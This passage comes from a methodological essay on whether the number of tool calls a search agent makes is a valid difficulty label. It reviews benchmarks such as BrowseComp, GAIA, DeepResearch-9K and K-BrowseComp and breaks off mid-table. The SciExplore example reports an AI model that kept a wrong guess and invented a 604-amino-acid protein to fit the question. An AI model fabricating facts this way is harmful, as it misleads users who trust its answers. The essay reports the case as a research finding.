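In AgentHop, GPT-5.3 codex answered 48.6% of the questions correctly without any tools and 82.5% with them. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model probably knew or could work out many of the answers without calling a tool.

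Models also know some of the answers to BrowseComp, which is not multiple choice. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of whether search agents actually search, tested six models on it without tools. Each model had four attempts per question and got credit if any was right. Scores ranged from 20.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5. These are high for a test of search, though they would be lower with one attempt.

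The same team then tested what happens when a search can't succeed. They took BrowseComp-Plus, the version with a fixed set of documents, and removed every document that supports an answer. The search tool still worked normally, but it could return only irrelevant or misleading documents. If the models had simply fallen back on what they knew, they would have scored about as well as they did without tools. Instead, every model did much worse:

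| Model | No tools | Search, with the evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

*LiveBrowseComp* explains this by proposing that agents guess an answer from prior knowledge, use search to confirm it, and are misled when they find no confirmation. That fits the results, but the instructions may account for part of the gap. Without tools, the prompt told models to make their best educated guess and commit to it. With search, the default prompt told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent following the second prompt has good reason to withhold a remembered answer it can't confirm. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the drop comes from agents being misled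 and how much from caution.

These runs show that a call count can be large or small for reasons unrelated to finding evidence. Any correct answer in them had to come from memory, reasoning or luck, however many searches the agent made first.

The team also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. This share rose above 60% late in a run.

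Proposing candidates in order to rule them out is a normal part of the search on BrowseComp questions, so it doesn't follow that over half of the queries were checks on a remembered answer. To tell the two kinds of query apart, a researcher would have to look at whether the agent already favoured the answer before it searched.

Agents also often overlooked evidence they had found. After a search returned a document supporting the answer, the evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds in only 25% to 32% of cases, depending on the model. An agent that overlooks this evidence will probably keep searching, which raises its call count even though it already has what it needs.

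A wrong guess can also lead a model to a worse answer than it would give from memory. One SciExplore question describes a drug for sore throats and asks which of its target proteins is 604 amino acids long. Without search, a model correctly named prostaglandin G/H synthase 2. With search, it settled on a protein involved in pain signals, then found that this protein has about 1,956 amino acids. It kept the guess and invented a 604-amino-acid version of the protein to fit the question. Those searches would count in the log like any others, even though the model did better without them.

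*LiveBrowseComp* introduces 335 new questions designed to prevent models from answering from memory. Each depends on at least one obscure fact from the previous 90 days, such as a newly disclosed software flaw or the release of a little-known film. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With tools, the 11 models tested scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp.

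The new questions were about equally hard for people, who solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, in similar amounts of time. Many agent runs on BrowseComp ended after very few search turns, but these short runs largely disappeared on the new questions, where most runs were longer.

This is good evidence that many of the short BrowseComp runs were quick checks of answers the model already suspected. It isn't conclusive, because the two sets contain different questions, and a search service may be worse at finding obscure pages that are only weeks old. A researcher can check a single question by running the same model without tools. If the model still gives the right answer, a run of two or three calls is poor evidence of how hard that answer is to find.

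## The argument for using tool calls as a difficulty label

Some researchers skip such checks and use the call count itself as a difficulty label. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains research agents on machine-written questions, reports that an agent built on DeepSeek-v3.1 averaged 11.2 calls on 5,000 of its questions. This is far more than on comparable question sets, and the paper takes it as evidence that its questions are harder. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which describes a medical search agent, uses call counts to compare 500 of its training questions with BrowseComp. Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch averaged 27.2 calls on the medical questions and 32.3 on BrowseComp, and the paper concludes that the two sets are about equally difficult.

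Both comparisons cover only questions that the agent could solve. This keeps hopeless runs out of the averages but also removes the hardest questions, which a difficulty label should rank highest. If Tongyi DeepResearch failed on more of the BrowseComp questions than the medical ones, the filter also made the two sets look more alike than they are.

### Three premises

Papers that use the label rarely spell out why it should work. The reasoning seems to be:

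1. Harder questions need more calls.
2. An agent uses more calls on questions that need more.
3. The order of questions that results for one agent also holds for others.

If all this is true, one agent's call counts rank questions by difficulty.

To show that harder questions need more calls, a researcher has to measure difficulty without using call counts, for example by how many different agents solve each question, and then run an agent at several budgets to find how many calls each question needs. If "hard" meant "takes many calls", the claim would be true by definition, and the label would give no information about whether an agent is likely to fail. Some questions are hard for reasons that extra calls can't fix, such as a photograph that the agent misreads. Even for search questions, Tang and colleagues found in SciExplore that the number of hops was a poor guide to which ones agents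 got wrong.

The easiest way to test whether an agent makes more calls when a question needs more is to use tasks whose size the researcher controls. *Anchor* (2026) comes close to this by generating 300 tasks in business-management software from settings such as the number of manufacturing and purchase orders. Agents solved fewer of the larger tasks, and in successful runs the settings correlated with the number of steps. But these tasks suit the argument unusually well, because more orders mean more records to process.

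Tool-call counts track difficulty less closely in other studies. On a set of command-line tasks in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), Gemini took a median of 8 turns, although the median depth of the tasks was 1 on the paper's scale. Agents can also make fewer tool calls on harder questions. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three agents on unsolved biomedical research questions, and on the harder ones, two of the three made no tool calls at all more than 60% of the time.

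Call counts can rank questions in the same order across agents even when the agents make different numbers of calls. If one agent always makes five times as many calls as another, their rankings are identical. So the five-fold spread in median steps between coding agents in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) isn't a problem by itself. But the rankings can differ when agents make their extra calls on different questions. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts to several agents, and GPT searched the web for 14% of them while Claude searched for 83%. GPT's search count is zero for the other 86%, so it can't be used to rank those prompts against one another.

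Each premise may also be true on average without the conclusion following. Suppose that difficulty has a correlation of 0.7 with calls needed, and that calls needed has a correlation of 0.7 with calls used. If nothing else connects difficulty with calls used, the correlation between them is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. But something else may connect them, and in that case the two figures of 0.7 guarantee very little. The correlation can lie anywhere in the range

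0.7² ± (1 − 0.7²) = 0.49 ± 0.51

which runs from −0.02 to 1. An agent that gives up early on the hardest questions would push it towards the bottom of that range. Evidence for the separate premises therefore can't replace a direct comparison of call counts with an independent measure of difficulty.

### Human searchers and GAIA's levels

Before AI agents existed, researchers who study how people search the web already knew that people tend to issue more queries when they are struggling. But query counts are an imperfect measure of difficulty, because people also issue many queries when they are happily exploring a topic.

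GAIA, a test set for AI assistants from 2023, turned human effort into official difficulty levels. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, sorted 466 questions into three levels by the number of steps and tools that human annotators used when they wrote them:

- Level 1 questions generally take at most five steps and no more than one tool. One asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to a US government website.
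- Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and combine several tools.
- Level 3 questions may take any number of steps and tools. One starts from a photograph of two astronauts, asks the agent to identify the smaller one's astronaut group, and ends with the member of that group who spent the least time in space.

These boundaries are loose. Mialon and colleagues might put a question with fewer than ten steps in level 3 if it involved complicated web navigation, so the levels include some human judgement.

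Unlike an agent's call counts, GAIA's step counts exist before any agent runs, so an agent's unnecessary calls can't inflate them. They are closer to an estimate of the calls needed, but for a person who already knew where the facts were. The annotators built most questions from sources they had in hand, so their steps leave out much of the searching a newcomer would have to do.

Mialon and colleagues compared the levels with AI systems' scores and found that scores fell as the level rose. GPT-4 with tools solved at most 30% of level 1 questions and none at level 3. People scored 92% overall and took about 6 minutes on the simplest questions and 17 on the most complex. These results support the broad ordering of the levels, but the AI systems tested were weak. GPT-4 with plugins scored 15% overall, while two years later the best entry on the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reached 64.8%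 on GAIA's public questions.

Human effort also doesn't always reflect how hard a task is for an agent. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, 76.3% of the tasks that people expected to be hard were hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of those that people expected to be easy. Closing a pop-up window that moves around the screen is trivial for a person but hard for an agent that sees only occasional screenshots.

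### DeepResearch-9K

Wu, He and colleagues (2026) state the assumption in *DeepResearch-9K*: "the more difficult the problem, the more times the search tool is called". Their set contains 9,000 machine-written questions for training and testing research agents, with 3,000 at each of three difficulty levels. They say the levels are measured by the number of tool calls required.

The levels come from the instructions given to the language model that wrote the questions. The process started from people, places and dates in older multi-hop question sets such as HotpotQA. For level 1, the model picked three facts about one entity and replaced names with close descriptions, such as "the capital of China" for Beijing. For level 2, it linked three entities in a chain and made some of the descriptions vaguer. For level 3, it built a chain of five or six entities, removed all names, exact dates and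 exact places, and wrote everything as one dense paragraph.

Tongyi DeepResearch then attempted every question, and another language model judged its answers:

| Level | Searches intended | Average calls used | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 4.30 | 2,174 of 3,000 | 72.47% |
| 2 | more than 1 | 10.74 | 2,140 of 3,000 | 71.33% |
| 3 | at least 15 | 20.23 | 712 of 3,000 | 23.73% |

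The average number of calls rises at each level, which Wu and colleagues treat as confirmation that their method works. The increase does show that the instructions changed how much the agent searched, but its size did not predict how much accuracy would fall. From level 1 to level 2, calls rose 2.5-fold while accuracy fell by only 1.1 points, a difference small enough to be chance. From level 2 to level 3, calls did not quite double, yet accuracy fell by almost 48 points.

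A plausible explanation is that level 2 questions have more links to follow but aren't much harder, because the agent can usually follow them. Level 3 adds more links, vaguer descriptions and more convoluted sentences at once, so the results can't show which of these made the agent fail.

The three levels' average call counts are in the right order, which is some support for the argument, since it claims only that call counts rank questions by difficulty. But three averages are thin evidence for a ranking of 9,000 questions, and call counts varied widely within levels 2 and 3. A more informative test would check whether, within a level, the questions that took 30 calls had a lower solve rate than those that took 12. Wu and colleagues released the agent's trajectories, so a first version of this test would take little work.

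It would be better to take the call counts and the solve rates from different agents, since going wrong can itself make a run longer. On the same question, agents that answered correctly made 14 fewer searches on average than agents that failed, according to *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026).

Wu and colleagues built DeepResearch-Hard, their subset of especially hard questions, from the 3,974 questions that Tongyi DeepResearch got wrong, rather than selecting by call count. Of these, 2,288 come from level 3, 860 from level 2 and 826 from level 1, so more than two-fifths come from the levels that were supposed to be easier.

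Failure is a more direct sign of difficulty than a long run, but it can mislabel questions. The results include only one verdict per question, so a single unlucky run can put an easy question in the hard set. A question with a wrong official answer would also end up there.

### A question with a faulty clue

Wu and colleagues print one level 3 question in full, along with a record of the agent's search. The question describes a mountain where a lawgiver received commandments on stone tablets, a monastery at its foot, and an ancient biblical manuscript that a European scholar brought to light there in the 19th century. It says that parts of the manuscript are now in "a major academic library" in a city that was "once divided during the Cold War", and asks for the library's name. The official answer is Leipzig University Library.

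Most of the clues fit. The mountain is Sinai, the monastery is Saint Catherine's, the manuscript is the Codex Sinaiticus and the scholar is Constantin von Tischendorf. Leipzig University Library holds some of the manuscript's leaves. But Leipzig was never a divided city, as Berlin was during the Cold War. It lay entirely within East Germany. The language model that wrote the question seems to have confused a city in a divided country with a divided city.

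The printed record contains only two tool calls. The first identifies the monastery and the manuscript. The second returns Leipzig University Library, with a note that Leipzig is in the former East Germany, and the agent decides that this fits the "divided" clue. The record may have been shortened for print, but as printed it is an odd example of a level that should take at least 15 searches. The agent's carelessness also happened to help, because it reached the official answer by accepting a false clue.

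A more careful agent would notice that Leipzig doesn't fit and keep looking. It might check three libraries in Berlin, then one each in Jerusalem and Nicosia, which were also divided during the Cold War. At one call per library, its count would rise from 2 to 7. The extra calls would come from a mistake in the question, not from a longer chain of facts or better-hidden evidence. An agent that read the clue more literally would make more of them.

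The agent might then return to Leipzig, since the other clues point there, or it might decide that no library fits and be marked wrong. In the second case, the fault would raise the call count and lower the accuracy, so the question would look hard by both measures and comparing them would not reveal the fault. One example doesn't show how common such faults are in DeepResearch-9K, but quality control relied on automatic rules rather than human reviewers. Some of the agent's 2,288 wrong answers at level 3 may therefore be due to bad questions.

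Problems in the documents can have a similar effect. *DeepStress* (2026) tested search agents on the same questions with lower-quality documents. Agents based on GPT models generally searched more as the documents got worse, especially when set to reason at length. Most of the specialised open-weight agents searched about as much as before. So a question's difficulty label can change because its evidence got worse, and the change depends on the agent used to label it.

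### A test on travel requests

*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests the label most directly. Its benchmark, TravelBench, contains real requests to Amap, Alibaba's map service, such as finding a restaurant near a landmark or planning a route with a stop to charge a car. Agents have ten tools, including place search, route planning, train and flight search, and weather forecasts. In 500 of the requests, the agent has all the information it needs. In another 500, it has to ask the user for details, and a language model plays the user.

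Cheng and colleagues ranked the requests in each group by number of tool calls and compared GPT-5.1's scores on the whole group with its scores on those with the most calls. On requests that didn't require asking the user questions, it scored 74.25 out of 100 overall, 67.62 on the top 100 requests and 64.88 on the top 50. On requests that did, the corresponding scores were 70.13, 63.21 and 60.31.

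Because these groups overlap, the averages understate the differences. Simple arithmetic separates them:

| Rank by number of calls | No questions to the user | Questions to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 64.9 | 60.3 |
| 51–100 | 70.4 | 66.1 |
| 101–500 | 75.9 | 71.9 |

In both groups, GPT-5.1 scored lowest on the requests with the most tool calls, higher on the next 50 and highest on the rest. How much this pattern supports using call counts as a difficulty label depends on which agent's calls were used to rank the requests.

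The paper doesn't specify which models' tool calls produced the ranking. The dataset gives each request an average number of calls across four models, which appear to include GPT-5.1. If the ranking used this average, about a quarter of the runs behind it came from GPT-5.1, the model under test. If it used GPT-5.1's calls alone, the test would be closer to circular, because a run that goes badly tends to be long and to score badly even when the request is easy. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real requests from scientists, seven of nine models scored worse on their longer runs.

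GPT-5.1's overall scores in this test differ slightly from the 73.81 and 71.31 in the paper's main results, so the test may have used new runs. That would reduce the circularity, but GPT-5.1 could still struggle with the same requests each time for reasons that other models don't share.

The scoring is a separate problem because it can penalize a run for its length, even if the user gets an equally good answer. A language model judges each run from 1 to 5 on several criteria. Under the criterion for planning and tool use, it is instructed to mark down redundant or unnecessary calls.

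This could be enough to matter. Requests that need no questions to the user have three criteria, each with a range of four points, so losing one point on one criterion lowers the score by

100 / (3 × 4) ≈ 8.3

That is almost exactly the gap between the 100 requests with the most calls, which scored 67.6, and the other 400, which scored 75.9. If the judge took an average of one extra point off the longer runs for unnecessary calls, this alone would explain the gap. The published results don't show how often the judge took points off for this reason.

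A cleaner test would rank the requests by the number of tool calls some models made, then score a different model on its final answers alone. Cheng and colleagues call the count a "coarse but practical proxy" and use it mainly to describe the spread of difficulty in their benchmark, and the evidence is reasonable for that purpose.

### What the label gets right

Call counts are appealing largely because they take almost no human work to collect. By contrast, Mialon and colleagues estimate that writing and checking one GAIA question took two hours of annotators' time. At that rate, 10,000 questions would take one person about ten years of full-time work. *QuarkMedSearch* describes tens of thousands of generated questions, so human checks on that scale were hardly practical.

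The label also tends to work for large groups of tasks. In the TAE-Bench results from Liu and colleagues, all 27 models were less accurate and made more calls on average on strategy tasks than on routine ones. Strategy tasks require the agent to work out something unstated. Of the 43 strategy tasks, 25 were each solved by at most eight models, compared with 15 of the 148 routine tasks. Runs averaged at least 50 calls on 65% of the strategy tasks and 17% of the routine ones. In *InData* (2025), a set of data-analysis questions, the four best models averaged about 16 calls on the hard questions, many more than on the easy ones.

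Call counts can separate easy from hard runs across several test sets too. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) pooled an agent's runs on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, GAIA and another research test. Accuracy was generally higher in runs with fewer calls, and only 17.5% in runs with more than 40 rounds of tool calls. Runs with no calls were an exception, with lower accuracy than runs with a few.

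Averages over many models hide some large exceptions. Google's Gemini-4-Argon made almost the same number of calls on TAE-Bench's routine tasks (21.1 on average) as on its strategy tasks (21.2), even though its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 39.5%. *DISCERN* (2026), which tests agents on scientific analysis, found that models differ similarly in token use. Depending on the model, the median number of tokens used on the hardest third of tasks was 1.00 to 1.86 times that on the easiest third. A model at the bottom of that range uses as many tokens on hard tasks as on easy ones, so its token use can't serve as a difficulty label.

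Individual tasks are harder to rank than groups. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared the tokens that agents used on 500 programming tasks with experts' estimates of how long each task would take a person. The two were modestly correlated, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.32. About 7% of the tasks that experts estimated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task estimated at over an hour.

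Such errors matter less when the label is used to arrange training than when it decides which questions go into a test, because training can adjust the difficulty as it goes, while a question in a fixed test set keeps its wrong label. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang et al., 2026) uses the expected number of calls, within a narrow range of one to three, as one of several settings that make training tasks harder. Other settings include how clearly the simulated user writes. After each batch, the system raises the overall difficulty if the agent's average reward is above 0.5 and lowers it if the average is below 0, on a scale where full success earns 1 and serious failure earns −1. If a task with three expected calls turns out to be easier than planned, the agent earns more reward and the system moves on to harder tasks.

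## What a high call count says about how an agent searched

Researchers also read call counts as evidence about the search itself. Studies of long runs point to five main causes of a high count, which look different in the trajectory:

| Cause | What the trajectory shows |
|---|---|
| Many candidates to rule out | Queries name new candidates, and the agent rejects them for stated reasons |
| Careful checking | The final answer already appears in the agent's reasoning, and later calls test it |
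| Search drift | Queries change their wording but bring back the same documents and settle no further clues |
| Forgotten leads | The agent writes down a plan or a candidate and never follows it up |
| Evidence that can't be found | Queries vary, but no result contains a supporting document |

One run may show several of these. Li and colleagues print some runs by a small agent they trained on OpenResearcher's trajectories. One question describes a singer through five clues, including a song shortlisted for a US presidential campaign. On its 12th turn, the agent opened a news report that listed "Suddenly I See" among the songs Hillary Clinton's campaign was considering. The song is by KT Tunstall, who was the correct answer. The agent repeated Tunstall's name in its reasoning, then found that a Céline Dion song had won the contest. It spent another 77 turns trying to fit Dion to the other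 clues, and gave her as its answer after 90 calls. The agent had forgotten a lead, and many of its later calls were checks on the wrong candidate.

In another run, the agent made 64 searches and never opened a page, although it had a tool for that. It moved from one famous name to the next and finally guessed Tyler, the Creator, but the correct answer was the Ghanaian musician Gyedu-Blay Ambolley. A third run took 23 calls. The agent made three of them to confirm what it had already read, that the logo of the outdoor brand Snow Peak is a stylised snow crystal.

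Failed searches can also have low counts. On a question about a battle monument, the agent repeatedly wrote that it would search, but it made only one call in 100 turns and never answered.

### Signals of drift and checking

Reading thousands of runs by hand is impractical. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, instead compute several signals at each step. Document novelty is the share of a search's results that the agent has not seen before:

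Nov*ₜ* = |*D*ₜ \ *D*₁:ₜ₋₁| / |*D*ₜ|

Here *D*ₜ is the set of documents returned by the search at step *t*, and *D*₁:ₜ₋₁ is the set from all earlier steps. If a search returns five documents and four have appeared before, novelty is 0.2. Query diversity measures how much a query differs in meaning from the previous one, so a near-copy scores close to 0. Criteria coverage is the average score across the question's requirements, where each requirement scores 1 if the agent has fully covered it, 0.5 if it has partly covered it and 0 otherwise.

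Together, these signals can distinguish between causes that produce the same high call count. Low diversity and low novelty suggest search drift. If calls continue after coverage is complete, the agent is probably checking. High novelty with flat coverage is harder to interpret, because the agent may be ruling out candidates one by one or looking for evidence that the documents don't contain.

Soudani and colleagues also tested whether seven agents needed their later calls. At each step they asked the agent for an answer on a separate branch, so that the main run was unaffected. In one example, the answer was available at step 8 but the agent went on to step 23. On BrowseComp-Plus, most of the agents came close to their final accuracy within several steps, though GLM-4.7 and Tongyi DeepResearch kept improving gradually. *SAAS* (2026), a study of unnecessary searching, followed an agent during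 training that rewarded only correct answers. The share of searches the agent made after finding enough evidence rose to about 50%.

Some of these calls may still be useful checks, but others are harder to justify. In one successful TAE-Bench run that Liu and colleagues describe, the agent kept taking finer measurements after it had every value it needed.

Plain repetition seems to be less common. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of how models organise their searches, compared 5,577 pairs of consecutive queries. The second query was the same search with a different word order, format or synonyms in only 9% of them. But drift can be more gradual. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of more than 14 million real search requests, describes a run in which the agent broadened its query, narrowed it again, and then made small edits from the third query to the eighth while looking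 for much the same thing.

### Long failures in OpenResearcher

OpenResearcher provides call counts for about 97,000 trajectories. Li and colleagues took roughly 6,000 questions from MiroVerse and searched the web using each question and its answer. They mixed the resulting 10,000 gold documents into 15 million ordinary web pages. GPT-OSS-120B, which did not see the answers, then attempted each question 16 times, with up to 150 turns per attempt and ten results per search.

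The team discarded runs that overflowed the model's context, contained malformed calls or reached no conclusive answer within the limit. This removed some of the longest failures, but probably not many, because the team kept about 96,000 runs, roughly the total from 16 attempts at each of 6,000 questions. The model answered correctly in 56.7% of the remaining runs.

| Calls per run | Successful runs | Failed runs |
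|---|---|---|
| Average | 38.4 | 71.7 |
| Median | 24 | 79 |
| Average searches | 22.1 | 48.8 |
| Average pages opened | 13.4 | 19.6 |
| Average uses of *find* | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Failed runs averaged 33.3 more calls than successful ones, and 26.7 of those extra calls (80%) were searches. Li and colleagues conclude that failure comes from "inefficient or misdirected" searching rather than too little of it, and that failing agents keep rewording their queries without getting closer to the evidence.

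Call counts varied widely around the averages. Some successful runs took more than 100 calls, and the failed runs fell into two groups, one short and one long. In *SearchAuditor*'s collection of failed runs, the median was only 21 calls.

The counts are consistent with search drift but don't establish it. A high number of searches per opened page could mean that the agent wrote poor queries, or that it wrote sensible queries for obscure facts and saw few results worth opening. Measuring how similar the queries were, or how many new documents they returned, would help distinguish these two cases.

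### What happened to the gold documents

In a separate set of runs on BrowseComp-Plus, Li and colleagues tracked whether the agent found and opened gold documents. The agent answered correctly 86.72% of the time when it opened at least one gold document and 7.9% of the time when it opened none. A gold document appeared in the search results in 99.38% of the correct runs, and accuracy was 61.84% when one appeared.

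These percentages are consistent with one run on each of the 830 questions, so the number of runs in each group can be calculated from them. The table is based on the assumption that every gold document the agent opened had appeared in its search results.

| How close the agent got | Runs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a gold document | 527 | 457 | 86.7% |
| Had one in its search results but opened none | 246 | 21 | 8.5% |
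| Had none in its search results | 57 | 3 | 5.3% |

Of the 349 wrong answers, 225 (almost two-thirds) came from runs in which a gold document appeared in the results but the agent never opened one. In another 70, the agent opened a gold document and still answered wrongly, as it did with KT Tunstall. Only 54 came from runs in which the agent's queries never returned a gold document.

This conflicts with Li and colleagues' view that the main bottleneck is writing queries rather than choosing pages, at least on BrowseComp-Plus. But the agent may have had no good reason to open those documents, since the short excerpt in a search result may mean little to it before it has thought of the right candidate.

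For the same reason, the gap between 86.72% and 7.9% overstates the effect of opening a page. Agents often open a page because it names a candidate they already suspect, so the runs that opened gold documents were probably closer to the answer before they opened them. Those runs may also have had easier questions.

The results may not apply to the 97,000 MiroVerse runs either. When Li and colleagues removed the gold documents from that collection and reran the questions, accuracy fell from 56.9% to 43.8%. The agent still answered many of the questions using other pages or its memory.

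### Hard questions or bad searches

Harder questions could produce the same difference in call counts without any misdirected searching. Suppose that half the questions are easy and half are hard. The agent solves 90% of its attempts at the easy ones and always takes 25 calls, whether it succeeds or fails. It solves 20% of its attempts at the hard ones and always takes 80 calls. For 100 attempts of each kind, the average for successful runs is

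(90 × 25 + 20 × 80) / 110 = 35

and the average for failed runs is

(10 × 25 + 80 × 80) / 90 ≈ 74

These figures are close to OpenResearcher's 38.4 and 71.7, and the overall solve rate of 55% is close to its 56.7%. Yet in this example a failed run is never longer than a successful run on the same question. *SearchSwarm* attributes its own long failures to the difficulty of the questions. Averages over all questions can't show which explanation is right.

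Comparing runs on the same question helps, but the choice of agents still matters. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, GLM 5.1 was the most accurate agent, with a median of 14 searches, and GPT-OSS-120B was the least accurate, with a median of 33. Pooling runs from agents like these will make failed runs look long on any question, because more of the failures come from the agent that searches more. The difference in search counts between failed and successful runs then reflects both which agents tend to fail and what goes wrong when they do.

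The cleanest comparison is between repeated attempts by one agent at the same question. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison, mainly for programming tasks. It studies programs that try to predict from the first few turns whether a run will fail. The usual score for such a predictor is the AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

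Task difficulty can easily inflate this score. An agent solved one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor based only on the task, which gives every attempt at the second task a higher risk of failure, scores 0.9 across the 20 runs. Within either task it scores 0.5, because it gives every attempt the same risk.

Predictors that used the runs themselves had much the same problem. On 67,074 runs by one coding model, a predictor that used the first two to twenty turns scored about 0.66 to 0.67 across all tasks, but only 0.49 to 0.50 when comparing attempts at the same task. On another set of runs by three weaker models, the score within tasks rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. So early signs that a run was going wrong were often just signs of a hard task, and later turns gave better evidence.

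These predictors used only the start of each run, and coding differs from search, so the results don't settle what the long failures in OpenResearcher mean. Li and colleagues ran 16 attempts at each question and released the trajectories, so other researchers can compare successful and failed attempts at the same question.

Even if the failed attempts turn out to be longer, luck could explain part of the difference. Suppose that, for the invented question with 40 composers who trained as pharmacists, the agent checks them in random order but has to give up after 20 checks. Half of its attempts succeed, after an average of 10.5 checks, and the other half fail after 20. The failed attempts include almost twice as many checks, although the agent searched the same way each time. Successful attempts tend to be shorter because an agent can stop once it finds the answer. To show that the failures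 involved worse searching, a researcher would also have to look at the queries and the documents.

### Right and wrong answers in K-BrowseComp

*K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, June 2026) reports a similar pattern across ten models. Native Korean speakers wrote and checked 300 questions about Korean media, places, education and other subjects. Each model attempted each question once, with at most 10 search calls.

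| Model | Accuracy | Calls when right | Calls when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 7.09 | 9.21 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.7% | 7.88 | 9.51 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.7% | 8.23 | 9.38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.0% | 7.47 | 9.80 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.3% | 5.20 | 8.10 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 12.0% | 8.11 | 9.69 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 11.3% | 5.26 | 6.73 |
| K-EXAONE | 10.3% | 8.35 | 9.45 |
| A.X-4.0 | 5.3% | 2.38 | 1.43 |
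| HyperCLOVAX | 2.3% | 6.71 | 6.84 |

Eight models made clearly more calls when they answered incorrectly than when they answered correctly. HyperCLOVAX made about the same number either way, and A.X-4.0 made fewer when it was wrong. Lee and colleagues found that A.X-4.0 often accepted a plausible excerpt before checking all the clues, so its failed runs seem to be short because it stopped searching too early, not because the questions were easy. But it had only 16 correct runs, so its average call count for those is uncertain.

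Because runs were capped at 10 calls, the counts don't show how long many of the failed runs would have been. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 9.80 calls when it was wrong. A run that stopped before the cap made at most 9 calls, so at most 20% of these runs can have stopped early, and at least 80% used all 10 calls.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the cap was limiting the models by doubling it to 20 calls for two of them on a fixed set of 100 questions, 20 of them machine-written. Gemma's accuracy changed from 29% to 28%, and K-EXAONE's from 12% to 16%. With only 100 questions, changes this small could easily be chance, so the test can't show whether a larger budget helps. Gemma was also a poor choice for the test because its failed runs on the main questions averaged 8.10 calls, so some had ended before reaching the cap and raising it wouldn't have affected them. Switching to another search engine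 had a larger effect on Gemma, lowering its accuracy to 17%.

Lee and colleagues think that models often fail because they lose track of candidates and clues, and their examples support this. One question asks for a K-pop group that meets several conditions. The model searched for each clue separately, applied the clues to different groups and answered Winner, which doesn't meet the condition about album releases, instead of Ladies' Code, the correct answer. More searches of the same kind would have produced more facts without combining them. But the examples don't show how often this happens or how much of the difference in call counts it explains.

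### Leads that agents never followed

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RE-TRAC*, gave GPT-5 the trajectory of each failed BrowseComp run, told it that the answer was wrong, and asked whether the agent had explored all the clues and branches it had planned to try. They report unexplored branches in 93.0% of GLM-4.7's failed runs, 92.7% of DeepSeek-V3.2's and 83.4% of Tongyi DeepResearch's.

Zhu and colleagues didn't classify successful runs, which may leave just as many branches unexplored, so their percentages don't establish that agents fail because they forget their plans. An agent that lists ten pharmacist composers and finds that the fourth fits has good reason to drop the other six. GPT-5's options for classifying runs also included those that filled the model's context while still working through their branches. Those agents hadn't forgotten their plans, and the paper doesn't specify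 whether such runs count towards the percentages.

Other studies show why the rate in successful runs matters. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), which tests agents that operate software through its screens, found at least one detour or loop in 51% of 1,294 successful runs. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), a study of agents on long tool-use tasks, found that agents retried a failed tool in about 47% of error events, whether or not the run later succeeded. Anyone who looked only at failed runs could easily have blamed the loops or retries for the failures.

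Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence by changing what the agent remembers. In their method, RE-TRAC, the agent makes several attempts. After each one, it summarizes the evidence it found, the questions still open and, for the strongest models, the leads it never pursued. The next attempt starts from this summary. If forgotten leads cause many failures, this should work better than the same number of independent attempts.

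RE-TRAC was tested with five models on 300 BrowseComp questions, with eight attempts each. The baseline was a vote among eight independent attempts, with each vote weighted by the model's stated confidence. RE-TRAC raised GLM-4.7's accuracy from 48.0% with voting to 60.7%. For the other four models, it beat voting by only 0.1 to 3.8 points, which could be chance on 300 questions. With o3, it also used about half as many tokens and tool calls as voting.

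This suggests that a record of earlier work helps some agents and saves others from repeating searches. It doesn't isolate the effect of forgotten leads, because the summary also contains verified facts and failed attempts. GLM-4.7 gained little from voting, so it may simply be bad at identifying which of its own answers are reliable. Running the method with and without the list of unexplored leads would be a more direct test.

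### Why more effort can still go with better results

In OpenResearcher and for most of the models in K-BrowseComp, runs with more calls did worse. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) seems to show the opposite, that agents did better when they used more tokens and tool calls. It reports that token use explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, meaning that this share of the differences in scores could be predicted from token use. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised the share to 95%.

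The two results can both be true, as an invented example shows. Two agents attempt the same 100 questions:

| Agent | Solved | Calls when right | Failed | Calls when wrong | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 80 | 10 | 9 |
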